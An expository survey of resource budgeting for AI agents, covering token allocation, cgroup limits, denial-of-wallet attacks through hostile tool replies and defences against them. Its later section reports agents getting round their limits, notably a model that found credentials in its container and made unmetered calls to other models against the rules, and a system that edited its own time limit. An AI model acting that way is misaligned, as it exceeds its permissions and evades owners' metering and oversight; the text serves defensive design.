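If 10,000 tokens of a 100,000-token budget are held in reserve and three agents have tasks with weights of 4, 3 and 2, the proportional method gives the agents 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000 tokens. When an agent finishes, its unused tokens join the reserve in a common pool. If the first agent uses only 25,000 tokens, the 15,000 left over increase the pool to 25,000, and the software can give some of that to an agent that needs more than its share.

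Ye and Tan tested conservation on a chain of three agents, in which a researcher gathered material, an analyzer looked for patterns and a reporter wrote up the result. The agents covered 50 topics, once with budgets totalling at most 100,000 tokens per topic and once without limits. The runs with budgets had no conservation violations.

That result concerns the amounts allocated. When the software assigned the three shares, it never let their sum exceed the total. In one run, an agent with a share of 40,000 tokens used 56,000, 40% over its share, before the monitor stopped it. The run still counted as free of violations because the sum of the assigned shares was within the total.

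A single overrun of this size can break the rule about consumption. In the three-way split above, if one agent used an extra 16,000 tokens and the other two spent their full shares, the reserve of 10,000 would be used up and the total would reach 106,000, which is 6,000 more than the pool. In Ye and Tan's run, the total would have stayed within 100,000 only if the other two agents had used no more than 44,000 between them.

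Report quality also seemed more consistent with budgets, though most of the difference came from one run without limits that failed badly. The standard deviation of the quality scores was 1.75 with budgets and 9.07 without. When Ye and Tan left that run out, the variance with budgets was only 1.4 times lower, and they estimated an 88.5% probability that it was lower at all.

Ye and Tan's software can also refuse a call in advance, which might have prevented the overrun. But Khan points out that developers have to invoke this check before every model call, and the software doesn't stop them from skipping it.

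## Limiting the subprocesses that tools start

Even software that checks every model call in advance does not limit what a tool does once it starts. Suppose an agent writes a 200-token request to run a project's test suite. At $10 per million output tokens, the request costs 0.2 cents. The tests use 4 GB of memory for two minutes and start a database server, which keeps running afterwards, using 500 MB of memory. The model gets back one line with the number of tests that passed.

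A token meter counts the request and the line of output, but not the memory, the processor time or the server. If the agent runs the tests ten times and each run leaves a server running, the servers hold 5 GB of memory, while the ten requests use only 2,000 tokens.

A token budget can leave out most of the cost of running an agent. In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) added up the cost of running agents on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 that don't need a graphics processor. The processor time and memory of the sandbox, the isolated environment where an agent's tools run, made up 16.4% of the total with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. With GPT-6 Luna, whose tokens cost a twentieth as much, they made up 74.2%, so a token budget would have covered only about a quarter of the cost.

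### How cgroups count a tool's processes

Linux control groups, or cgroups, can count and limit the resources that a group of processes uses. According to the official documentation, *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), every process belongs to exactly one cgroup, and a new process starts in the cgroup of the process that created it. If the host puts the agent's shell in a cgroup, the test suite and the database server it starts join that cgroup automatically.

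Groups form a tree, and a group's use includes that of all the groups below it. Suppose an agent's group has a memory limit of 8 GB and contains two tool calls, each in its own group with a limit of 6 GB. Linux allows this even though the two limits add up to 12 GB. If one call uses 5 GB, the other can use only 3 GB before the agent's group reaches its limit. Agent libOS likewise counts a process's model calls toward the use of that process and its ancestors.

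Each resource has its own limit.

| Setting | What it limits | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| cpu.max | Processor time in each short period | Processes wait for the next period |
| memory.high | Memory in use (soft limit) | Linux slows the processes and tries to free memory |
| memory.max | Memory in use (hard limit) | Linux kills a process if it cannot free enough memory |
| pids.max | Number of processes and threads | Linux refuses to start another |

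The limit on processor time caps the rate of use, not the total, so a group allowed 100 milliseconds in every 100 milliseconds can keep one processor core busy forever. Linux also keeps a running total for each group, so a host can enforce a fixed budget, like Ethereum's gas, by reading the total and stopping the group when it reaches the budget. The number of processes needs a separate limit because a program that keeps copying itself is likely to use up the available process numbers before it reaches a memory limit.

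Cgroups also help with the leftover database server. After a tool call, the host can check whether the call's group still contains a live process. If so, a single command kills every process in the group and the groups below it, including those still being created.

These limits work only if the agent cannot change them. Heo advises against giving users write access to the files that hold their own group's limits. Users can still create subgroups, but the limits on the parent groups apply to everything inside them.

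### Soft and hard memory limits

When a group exceeds its soft limit, Linux slows the group's processes and tries to recover memory, for instance by moving data to disk. Linux never kills a process for exceeding this limit, and in extreme conditions the group's memory use may rise further above it. The soft limit therefore works best if another program monitors the group and either gives it more memory or stops it.

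When a group of processes reaches its hard memory limit, Linux first tries to free memory and kills a process in the group if it can't free enough. If the agent's own program shares a group with its tools, Linux may kill the agent instead of a tool such as a test suite. The host can configure Linux to kill the whole group, so that part of a program does not keep running without the rest.

If a hard limit is set too low, a brief spike in resource use can end useful work. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes runs of an earlier version of Terminal-Bench under six resource settings. When the system killed a task's container as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. The figure fell to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and to 0.5% without a cap.

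The extra resources made little difference to the agents' success rate up to three times the recommended amount, because most of the killed tasks would have failed anyway. Larger amounts let agents use approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages. Success was 6 percentage points higher without a cap than under the strictest setting. Anthropic recommends setting a container's guaranteed resources separately from the limit at which the system kills it, which leaves room for short spikes.

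### Charging an activity instead of a process

Operating systems once charged most resources to individual processes. In *Resource Containers* (1999), Banga, Druschel and Mogul argued that this no longer suited web servers. One server process could handle thousands of connections, and the system could not measure each connection's use separately. A single request could also involve several processes. The system charged much of the work of handling network traffic to whichever process happened to be running, or to none.

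Banga and colleagues counted resource use by activity rather than by process. They gave each activity, such as serving one visitor, an account called a resource container. A thread, one sequence of execution within a process, could switch containers when it moved to another request. Switching took about 1 microsecond, compared with 338 microseconds to serve a small file over a new connection. A container could hold other containers, whose combined use had to stay within its limits.

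In one test, a web server started a separate program for each request that needed a custom page, and each program used about 2 seconds of processor time. With four programs running, the server got only 40% of the processor and delivered ordinary pages at 44% of its maximum rate. The researchers then put all the programs in a parent container, limited to 30% of the processor in one test and 10% in another. The system enforced both limits almost exactly, and the rate for ordinary pages stayed nearly constant as the number of programs rose from one to five.

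Some mainframe systems had already charged groups of processes together, but they could not divide the work of a single process. Cgroups are also poorly suited to dividing a process's work between groups. Heo advises against moving a process between them often, because moving it is slow and the memory it already holds stays charged to the old group.

### What coding agents use

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the processor and memory use of Anthropic's Claude Code in 144 runs on programming tasks. Claude Code used Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran on Anthropic's servers, in 33 runs and GLM-4.7-Flash, which ran on the same machine as the tools, in the other 111. The researchers set no limits and took a reading every second.

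| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Average processor use, as a share of one core | 13.2% | 7.6% |
| Share of time spent in tool calls | 28.5% | 35.8% |
| Share of memory bursts (over 300 MB) during tool calls | 98.5% | 67.3% |
| Runs with the same test command at least three times in a row | 85% | 97% |

The agent's own program used a steady 185 MB of memory. Test suites and software installations briefly raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB. In the most extreme run, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB. Such bursts lasted 1 to 2 seconds, so readings taken once a second may have missed the true peaks.

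Memory therefore ran out before processor time did. A machine with 128 GB could hold 32 to 64 agents if each reserved 2 to 4 GB for its peak, and those agents would use less than 36% of its 24 cores. Setting each agent's memory limit at its peak would leave over 90% of the reserved memory idle most of the time, but setting it at its average would kill agents during ordinary tests.

The number of output tokens in a run did not help to predict its peak memory. The correlation between the two was −0.14, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Memory use depended instead on the command. Git operations, which manage versions of code, added 13.5 MB on average, whereas one in twenty test runs with Haiku added more than 518 MB. Repeated tests could also leave up to 502 MB of memory in use.

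### A separate group for each tool call

Zheng and colleagues give each tool call its own child group because the agent's resource use is steady and its tools' use is not. A small program intercepts every shell command, creates the group and moves the command into it. When the command finishes, the program records its peak memory and running time and removes the group. Linux does not remove a group that contains a live process, so any server the command left running must be stopped first. The method needs no change to the agent, but it covers only tools that run through the shell.

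The agent can give a hint before each call, such as "memory:high" for a test suite or "memory:low" for reading a file. The system turns the hint into a soft limit. If the system has to kill the command, it returns a plain-language message with the command's peak memory use and a suggestion to try something smaller. The hints are advisory, and an agent that guesses too low can correct itself after the message.

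When memory is short, the system first slows low-priority commands, then freezes them, and kills a command only as a last resort. Killing the whole agent would lose its accumulated context, and starting a new container took 31–48% of the total time in the measured runs. The checks run inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because a separate monitoring program takes tens of milliseconds to react. At the fastest growth rate measured, 3 GB per second, memory use rises by 150 MB in 50 milliseconds, a twentieth of a 1-second burst.

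The results are preliminary. The researchers replayed three recorded memory traces, one with high priority and two with low, at 50 times their original speed. Together the traces needed about 1,233 MB at their peaks. With 1,100 MB available, ordinary Linux killed one of the low-priority processes, whereas AgentCgroup let all three finish and slowed the high-priority one by 2.8%. With 1,300 MB, AgentCgroup cut the high-priority process's 95th-percentile wait for memory from 71 to 50 milliseconds.

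The replay supports the claim that slowing a process can keep it from being killed. It does not test the hints, because the commands in a recording are fixed and no agent is there to respond to a hint by choosing a smaller one.

### Slowing a tool call or delaying it

Li and colleagues object that throttling slows tool calls, which can mislead an agent that measures speed. In AlgoTune, a set of tasks about making programs faster, the agent times several versions and keeps the fastest correct one. If other agents slow the machine during one measurement, the agent may reject a faster version.

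The TideSand system delays a tool call before it starts instead of slowing it down afterwards. The model's responses pass through a program on the host, which holds back any response containing a demanding tool call until the machine has enough free resources to run it. To the agent, this delay looks the same as a slow response from the model.

The system predicts the processor cores a call will need from the highest use in the sandbox's last three demanding calls. If the prediction is at least half the sandbox's limit, it reserves the entire limit. It releases the call only if

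cores in use + cores promised but not yet in use + new reservation ≤ 70% of all cores.

Suppose a machine has 50 cores, so the threshold is 35, and 26 cores are in use and 3 more are promised. If a call from a sandbox with an 8-core limit is predicted to use 5 cores, it would reserve all 8 and bring the total to 37, so it has to wait. If it is predicted to use 3 cores, the total is 32 and it can start. If the total left out the promised cores, several calls could claim the same free capacity, as subagents do when they share an unlocked balance.

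The system applies a similar test to memory traffic. When memory runs short, it moves to disk the data of sandboxes that are waiting for the model, then brings the data back before their next tool call. If the machine still becomes overloaded, the system stops selected calls and later restarts them from a saved state, which happened to fewer than 0.5% of calls in the experiments.

Li and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs on six combinations of model and task set, executing the tool calls for real. They measured the share of calls that took less than 10% longer than the slowest of five runs with fully reserved resources. This share was 52–84% under a port of AgentCgroup, 9–42% lower than under TideSand. TideSand also completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as a system that reserved each sandbox's full resources throughout.

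The port differed from the original AgentCgroup in important ways. It could not create a child group for each call, so its limits applied to the whole sandbox. It ran as an ordinary control program and derived hints from the type of command instead of asking the agent. It also raised a call's hint after 30 seconds of throttling instead of relying on the agent to respond to feedback. The low scores are good evidence that throttling distorts timing, but weaker evidence of how well the original would have done.

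The two systems also serve different purposes. Slowing a low-priority test suite is acceptable if the agent is only checking whether the tests pass, but not if it is measuring how fast they run.

Zheng and colleagues found that memory ran out first, while Li and colleagues found that the processor was the bottleneck on computation-heavy tasks. The difference probably comes from their choice of tasks. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes another system designed around a shortage of memory. When its developers turned off its control of memory growth on an 8 GB budget, the system had three out-of-memory failures and its total running time rose by 44%.

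### Work that a local group does not count

A cgroup counts processes on one machine, so it doesn't count work that an agent causes on other machines. Similarly, a WebAssembly guest can cause work in host functions that uses little fuel.

Some of this work happens on the same machine. If an agent sends a slow query to a database server that was already running, the server does the work in its own group. Banga and colleagues designed a system in which a web server could pass its container to a helper program along with the request, so that the helper's work counted against the right activity. Reumann, Mehra and colleagues later proposed "virtual services", which give each service a resource budget even when several share a database. Researchers have also found that cgroups attributed some work to the wrong party, and Heo acknowledges that this is likely for disk writes when several groups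 write to the same file.

Linux can limit how much of a graphics processor's memory a group of processes uses, but the cgroup documentation describes no limit on the processor's computing time. Li and colleagues leave sandboxes with graphics processors to future work.

Remote machines are outside the local group. An agent with access to a cloud account can rent a server with one short command. The group's measured usage includes only the small program that sends the request, while the server costs money until someone turns it off. At $2 an hour, a server forgotten for a 60-hour weekend costs $120. Killing the group does not stop the server, so the owner must either set a limit on the cloud account or withhold permission to rent servers.

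Paid services such as web search have the same problem on a smaller scale. A program started by a tool can bypass the software's count of the agent's requests if it can reach the service directly. The owner can prevent this by keeping the access key out of the sandbox and sending all requests to the service through a separate program that checks the budget.

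## How agent budgets are gamed and what resists it

An owner who keeps access keys out of the sandbox can meter every paid request, but the meter counts wasted requests just like useful ones. Outsiders can exploit this, even if the meter is sound, by making an agent do work its owner never wanted. An agent can also get around its own limit by changing it or by finding a resource that nobody meters.

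The people who attacked Ethereum in 2016 exploited underpriced operations, but they still paid for their gas. Someone who makes another person's agent waste tokens pays almost nothing because the model provider bills the agent's owner, so correct prices do not prevent this attack.

### How a tool's reply can raise the bill

A hostile reply from a tool can raise the cost of a task in two ways. It can give the agent a reason to continue, so that the task takes more calls or longer answers. It can also be large, and the owner pays for that text repeatedly because the software resends earlier results with every call. The two effects multiply, since each extra call includes the large reply again.

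Zhang and colleagues call content that stays in the context this way "persistent billable state". They call the attack "denial of wallet", a cloud computing term for forcing a customer to run up charges. The attacker only has to control what one of the agent's tools returns, for example by operating the tool or breaking into its server. The attacker doesn't need the owner's passwords or access to the owner's machine.

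Checking the format of replies does not stop the attack, because a reply can be correctly formatted and relevant to the task but still waste computation. The agent may also finish its task, so an owner who checks only the answer won't notice the attack. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had two safety models review full records of attacked runs. The models flagged fewer than 3% of the runs, probably because they screen for harmful content rather than wasted computation.

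### What the amplification figures compare

Reported amplification ranges from about 3 times to more than 14,000 times, but the baselines differ widely. Zhou and colleagues altered the text that tool servers sent to agents but left the final results intact. *Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) tested a hostile skill, an add-on containing instructions and a script, in the agent software OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions, some attacked and some harmless, with models from six families.

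| Work | Amplification | Measured quantity | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 66 to 658 | Output tokens per task | The same tools, unaltered |
| Dong and Lu | 2.7 to 16.4 | Input tokens per request | A normal request |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 14,293 | Input tokens in a whole session | The first call of the same session |

The figure of 658 is so high partly because Mistral Large generated only 87 tokens in its normal run, compared with 57,255 under attack. Seed-32B had the lowest amplification, about 66 times. It generated more tokens under attack (85,037), but its normal run was also longer, at 1,298 tokens. At $10 per million output tokens, the attacked run would cost 57 cents on Mistral Large and 85 cents on Seed-32B.

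Zhou and colleagues used a simulator and tasks that needed only one tool. Depending on the model and task set, 76% to 96% of attacked runs both produced the long series of tool calls and completed the task. An ordinary workload sharing hardware with the attacked agents slowed to about half its normal speed.

The figure of 14,293 is a session's total input divided by the input of its first call, which can be very short. It does not compare an attacked session with a harmless one. Long runs with no attacker also have high ratios, and in the earlier example of a 100-call run the ratio was 2,575.

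Zhang and colleagues' dollar figures are a better guide. Their most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, and the median for the 69 attacked sessions with a price above zero was about 72 cents. The most expensive of nine harmless sessions cost 2.5 cents, so the worst attack cost about 136 times as much. These sums are small for one session, but an operator may run thousands a day.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the first version of *Clawdrain* reported amplification of 6–7 times, and about 9 times in a costly failure. The revised version reports 2.7 to 16.4 times on three commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest ratio, but its cost rose from 2 cents to 29 cents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower ratio, but its cost rose from 19 cents to $1.01 under the most aggressive setting, and it did not return the expected result.

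Most of Gemini's extra cost came from rereading. It read 218,697 tokens and wrote 1,273. Dong and Lu calculated the 29-cent cost without the discount for cached tokens. About 90% of the input came from the provider's cache, so the actual bill would be lower.

The victim can also be the company that provides the agent. If it charges customers a flat fee, it pays for any tokens a customer wastes. Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026), in *OverServe*, tested such attacks on selected business tasks and raised the number of requests by up to 93.88 times. In one task, an agent that normally made five tool calls made 200, the most its limit allowed, in each of three runs, and still completed the customer's task correctly every time. Because the researchers selected the tasks, these figures may not be typical.

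### Attacks on memory and disk space

In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues looked for similar weaknesses in how agents use memory and disk space. Their tool, AgentDoS, scans an agent's code for operations that store data, then tests whether a user's requests can make those operations exhaust the machine's memory or disk space. It found 36 previously unknown weaknesses in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents. Fifteen have received identifiers in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws.

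A token budget would not prevent these attacks, because a short request can make an agent download a very large file. Even a limit on storage can fail if it covers too short a period. One agent limited the length of each session and the time for each download, but kept the downloaded files after the session ended. Files from many sessions could fill the disk even though each session stayed within its limits.

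Luo and colleagues found that developers keep most intermediate data because they cannot predict what an agent will need later. Many agents also lack complete limits on size. Stricter limits would help, but they might stop an agent reviewing scientific literature from downloading all the papers it needs.

### When a cap interrupts the task

A spending cap limits the owner's loss, but an attacker may still be able to use up the budget before the agent finishes. Suppose an agent has a budget of 1 million input tokens, starts with 2,000 tokens of context and needs 30 model calls. Each model call except the last leads to one tool call, which normally returns 1,000 tokens. The possible outcomes below assume a price of $2 per million input tokens and leave out the model's own text.

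| | Input tokens | Cost of input | Task finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal replies | 495,000 | $0.99 | Yes |
| Replies four times as long, no cap | 1,800,000 | $3.60 | Yes |
| Replies four times as long, with the cap | 968,000 | $1.94 | No, stopped after 22 calls |

The cap saves the owner $1.66 compared with an unlimited run, but the owner still pays almost twice the normal price and gets no result, so an attacker who wants to disrupt the agent's work has succeeded. Zhou and colleagues saw a related problem when they capped tokens and tool calls. The caps limited the cost of each session, but the attacks tended to use as much of the allowance as possible.

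A tight limit can also stop legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues tested a cap on consecutive rounds of tool use with 60 harmless tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps, and it interrupted all of them at the sixth turn. When they changed the rule to depend also on how fast the context was growing, it interrupted none.

### Compressing old results

The software can delete old tool results that make later calls expensive, but the agent may still need them. Zhang and colleagues compared three policies on 12 tasks that depended on earlier results: keeping every result in full, deleting all but the latest, and replacing old results with summaries of the relevant facts. Fixed rules produced the summaries, so they needed no extra model calls.

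The agent completed 2 of the 12 tasks on each of two providers' services when the software deleted results. When the software replaced results with summaries, the agent completed 10 tasks on one service and 11 on the other, about as many as when the software kept full results. In another set of tasks, where each new result repeated the facts so far, keeping full results cost 21% more than using summaries on one service and 30% more on the other. To produce the summaries, someone has to write rules that pick out the relevant facts, which is easier for structured results than for free text.

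Compression makes each call cheaper but does not limit the number of calls. Zhang and colleagues therefore added four checks before each model call, covering the size of the context, its growth since the previous call, the number of tool calls and the total cost. In a replay of 41 recorded attacks, the checks stopped every attack at all three strictness settings. The growth check usually triggered first, and at the middle setting it gave false alarms in 2 of 1,050 harmless runs.

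Recorded attacks cannot change in response to the defence, so the replay is weak evidence about attackers who adapt. In 25 live sessions, the checks stopped 23 attacks before the next model call, and the provider's limit on request size stopped the other two.

### Spending tied to verified progress

A fixed cap has to be high enough for the longest legitimate task, which leaves room for waste in shorter ones. Zhang and colleagues instead started with a budget of 10 cents and raised it to 13 and then 16 cents as the agent reached set milestones. The software around the agent checked each milestone itself rather than relying on statements from the model or a tool, because a hostile reply could contain a false claim of progress.

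Using the model Mistral Small 4 on 24 harmless tasks, they compared this with a fixed 10-cent cap. They turned off the other three checks for both.

| | Fixed cap | Cap that rises with progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Tasks interrupted before completion | 9 | 0 |
| Average cost | $0.099 | $0.113 |

The rising cap not only used milestones but also allowed up to 60% more spending, so a fixed cap of 16 cents might have let the agent complete just as many tasks. The experiment therefore shows that checking milestones need not hinder honest work, but it doesn't show how much the checks save under attack.

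Progress checks should help most when an attack keeps the agent busy without advancing the task. The session's budget then stays at the original 10 cents, though its last call may overshoot that. An attacker can still waste money while the agent makes real progress, up to the final limit of 16 cents. The method also needs milestones that software can verify, such as a changed database record, and these are harder to define for open-ended research.

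Zhang and colleagues suggest that the provider, the company, the developer and the user could each set limits, with the tightest one applying. Telescript's permits worked in a similar way in the 1990s. The researchers also looked for the four checks in 3,830 public code repositories for tool servers and related connection software that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Only 71 contained code resembling any of the checks, and none contained all four. But the checks belong in the software around the agent, so their absence from tool servers is weak evidence that agents lack them.

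### One budget for each subtask

If an agent gets a fresh budget whenever it retries a failed step, an attacker can raise its spending by making steps fail. BA-Agent, a system that Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, designed to prevent this, grants each subtask a budget only once. It works in five steps:

1. Before the run, the host divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks. The agent can change its plan within a subtask but cannot add new ones.
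2. When a subtask is ready to start, the host gives it a token budget based on harmless past runs and the size of its first request. Retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask does not renew the budget.
3. Every model and tool call passes through a gateway outside the agent. For each model call, the gateway reserves the maximum cost and settles the actual cost afterwards.
4. The host checks whether the subtask is complete by looking at the application's own records, such as the status of an order. It then starts the next subtask with a short summary in place of the earlier conversation.
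5. If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the host may let it draw on a recovery pool. All subtasks share the pool, and nothing refills it.

At every moment,

total budget = spent + reserved + held by subtasks + unallocated + recovery pool.

Suppose the total budget is 100,000 tokens, of which 20,000 are in the recovery pool, and a subtask receives 15,000. If it fails and retries three times with a fresh budget each time, it can use 60,000 tokens. Under BA-Agent's rules it can use at most 35,000, which is its own 15,000 plus the entire pool. But if it empties the pool, no other subtask can recover from a failure.

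Chen and colleagues tested BA-Agent on airline, retail, telecom and banking tasks, and on some simpler mock tasks. They compared it with an agent that had the same subtasks but no token budgets, gateway or recovery pool. With Qwen3.8-Flash, this unprotected agent used an average of 179,400 tokens per task when nobody attacked it. The results below are for each attack at its highest intensity.

| Attack | Tokens without protection | Tokens with BA-Agent | Reduction | Success without protection | Success with BA-Agent |
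|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool output | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points higher | 3 points lower |
| Text that stays in the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% | 43% |
| Repeated errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% | 48% |

BA-Agent saved the most tokens when a single tool reply was extremely long. It saved much less against text that stayed in the context, and the agent completed fewer tasks. In that test, BA-Agent reduced total token use but slightly increased the tokens used per completed task, from about 482,000 without protection to 495,000 with it (tokens divided by the success rate).

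The recovery pool kept many attacks from causing tasks to fail. Averaged over all intensities, it raised the success rate from 21% to 58% for persistent text, from 23% to 64% for oversized output and from 31% to 55% for repeated errors. Subtasks used less than 40% of the pool's tokens, so the improvement did not require a large increase in token use.

BA-Agent had little effect on harmless tasks overall. With Qwen, both agents completed 76% of them, and BA-Agent used 0.2% more tokens. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it completed 86%, compared with the other agent's 83%, and used 1.4% fewer tokens. The effect varied by subject, and with Qwen, BA-Agent used 9.1% more tokens on telephone tasks.

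The comparison tests the whole system at once, so it does not show how much of the saving came from the budgets rather than from limits on tool output or the short summaries between subtasks. The guarantee also depends on accurate token counts, a gateway the agent cannot bypass, and application records the host can trust. The system suits tasks with known steps, such as changing a booking, better than tasks where the agent has to discover the steps.

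### Agents that get round their own limits

In August 2024 Sakana AI presented The AI Scientist, a system that used language models to run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. Slashdot reproduced the company's account of two runs in which the system changed its own code. In one, the changed code kept launching itself. In the other, the experiments exceeded their time limit, and the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

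The system's change to its time limit is weak evidence that it was seeking more resources. Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* quotes the critic Jimmy Koppel, who pointed out that the coding tool worked by showing the model an error and asking for a fix. If the error was that time had run out, removing the limit was an obvious fix. The timing code may also have been part of the experiment that the system was supposed to edit, rather than the software that supervised the system.

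The agent's ability to edit the limit matters more to the design of a meter than its motive for doing so, because a program that removes a time limit to fix an error can run just as long as one that removes it to get more time.

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment in which one AI agent tries to improve another model by preparing training data, training the model and changing the software around it. In the main experiments, the agent could spend up to $500 per run on services for training, testing and calling models. A separate authorization service checked the remaining budget before each call and recorded the cost afterwards.

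This budget did not cover the agent's own thinking. The researchers paid for that separately, and the credentials for the agent's model were inside the container where it worked. In one run, Claude Opus 5 found those credentials soon after starting and used them to send requests to about 14 models. It compared its balance before and after and confirmed that the requests did not reduce the budget. The rules allowed only Opus 5 itself as a teacher (a model that helps produce training data), and only through a metered service.

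A second AI agent monitoring the run reported the requests. By the time the researchers stopped the run, Opus 5 had made 15 successful requests, using about 102,000 tokens worth 6 cents at list prices. The researchers excluded the run from their results.

The agent had barely started spending its $500, so a shortage of money does not explain this behavior. In the five comparable runs that counted, Opus 5 spent $1,910 of the $2,500 available. The loss was tiny, but the same credentials could have paid for far more if nobody had been watching and the account had no limit of its own.

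In another test where agents trained models, some agents also found access keys and used them without permission to generate training data. A few experimental cases do not show how often this happens in ordinary use, and researchers are more likely to notice it when they monitor every run.

### Keeping the meter out of reach

Sakana's AI Scientist could edit its own limit. In RSIGym, the budget service worked correctly, but the agent could use paid models without going through it. For a meter to be sound, the agent must be unable to change the counter or the limit, and must have no way to reach the resource except through the meter.

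Other systems separate the meter from the program it limits. A WebAssembly guest cannot access its fuel counter, and a host can prevent a group of Linux processes from changing their memory limit. An agent needs stronger separation than many ordinary programs because it can read files, write code and try several ways around an obstacle. If its budget is a number in a file it can edit, it may accidentally remove the limit while fixing a bug or cleaning up.

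RSIGym already applied this separation to its own services. The platform kept the credentials for the outside providers and gave each agent a single key, which worked only through the authorization service. Once the budget ran out, the service refused further paid work and stopped any training in progress. The researchers could have closed the remaining gap by also keeping the credentials for the agent's own model outside the container. The agent's calls would then have gone through a program that allowed only that model and counted every request.

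*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes an experiment that counts such calls. Each agent has 10 hours and 5 million tokens, and any calls it makes to its own model's interface come out of the same token budget. The budget charges for tokens according to type:

charged tokens = new input + 0.1 × cached input + 2 × output.

An agent could use the whole budget on 2.5 million output tokens or 50 million cached input tokens. Its internet traffic passes through a separate program that lets the researchers control and record which online services it uses. This removes the unmetered route that Opus 5 used, though an agent might still evade the budget by finding a service that the researchers failed to block.

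A rule in an agent's instructions can explain what the agent may do, but it does not enforce a limit. A setting in an agent framework may not enforce one either. In one case in Khan's catalogue, the software ignored the option meant to limit retries.

Network rules can block an action regardless of what the agent intends. In an RSIGym run without internet access, Opus 5 tried to direct a test to a model service in its own sandbox, where it could have recorded the incoming requests, but the sandbox's network rules blocked the connection.

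If an agent can get more budget by making progress, the progress check needs the same protection as the meter. Suppose a coding agent receives another $5 whenever a set of tests passes. If it can edit the tests, it can make them pass and collect the $5 without fixing the program. BA-Agent's host hides the completion conditions from the agent and checks them against the application's own records.

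## Telling an agent what it has left

Software outside an agent can show it the remaining balance, even if the agent has no access to its meter, so that the model can plan around it. Unlike an enforced limit, the balance is only text in the model's context, and the model may plan well with it, plan badly or ignore it.

*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) sets a limit and shows the agent how much it has left. The instructions state the total allowance, and the software adds an update each time the agent uses another tenth. When nine tenths are gone, the software prompts the agent to finish with its best answer. If the agent runs out before finishing, the software submits the latest output, which may not be the one the agent would have chosen.

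### Why a shown balance cannot replace a limit

Models often exceed a stated budget. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B repair 136 short Python programs, four times each. In one setup, the instructions gave a budget of 1,532 tokens but nothing enforced it. Runs used 9,281 tokens on average, six times the budget and only 8% less than runs with no stated budget. When the software enforced the same budget without telling the model, runs averaged 630 tokens.

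Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which models often exceeded a stated budget when it was tight. In *Agent in a Bottle*, many agents used up their stated budget of 5 million tokens and the software had to stop them. When the researchers kept the stated budget but stopped enforcing it, some agents produced substantially better results, so they had not planned their work to fit the budget.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown that some Claude models see as they work and calls it a "soft hint, not a hard cap". The model may go over the budget if interrupting an action would do more harm than finishing it. A separate setting caps the output of each request.

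This countdown also differs from the bill because it leaves out repeated context. In the earlier example of a 100-call run, the countdown would fall by about 150,000 tokens while the model processed 5.15 million tokens of input. An owner who wants to limit spending still needs a meter that counts repeated context.

### Whether more tool calls help

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents benefit from a larger allowance if they don't keep track of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent web searching. It had separate, equal caps on searches and page visits. In some runs, a tracker showed the used and remaining calls after each tool result.

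| Balance shown | Cap for each tool | Correct answers | Average searches | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| No | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| No | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

Raising the cap from 30 to 100 added less than half a search per question, because the agent usually stopped once it had a plausible answer or got stuck. With the tracker and a cap of 10, the agent did as well as with a cap of 100 and no tracker, and each question cost 31% less. When the cap stayed the same, adding the tracker raised the cost per question from 5.2 to 6.8 cents.

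The gain was larger when Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Given 50 tool calls per problem, the agent solved 36.8% without the tracker and 55.4% with it, at nearly the same cost. Without the tracker, it needed 60 calls per problem to reach 53.2%.

Showing the agent its balance may not explain all of the improvement, because the tracker also came with advice on strategy. The instructions for web searches recommended three to five varied queries at a time while at least 70% of the budget remained, and a single focused query once less than 30% remained. Liu and colleagues did not test the balance and the advice separately.

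A fuller system, BATS, plans its searches and checks its answers according to the remaining budget. It answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions correctly with a cap of 100 calls per tool. But it cost about $1.10 per question, 11 times as much as the plain agent with the same cap, because it kept making new attempts until the budget ran out. In a fairer comparison, where the plain agent also made repeated attempts and took a majority vote, BATS still did better for the same number of tool calls.

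### Comparing the budget with an unrelated sentence

Any extra sentence in a prompt can change a model's behavior, even one that doesn't mention a budget. Nabi and colleagues therefore told some agents, in a sentence of similar length, that the task belonged to a batch of automated evaluations.

| Added sentence | Programs repaired, no cap enforced | Programs repaired, cap enforced |
|---|---|---|
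| None | 73.5% | 53.5% |
| Unrelated | Not tested | 60.7% |
| Budget of 1,532 tokens | 76.5% | 57.9% |

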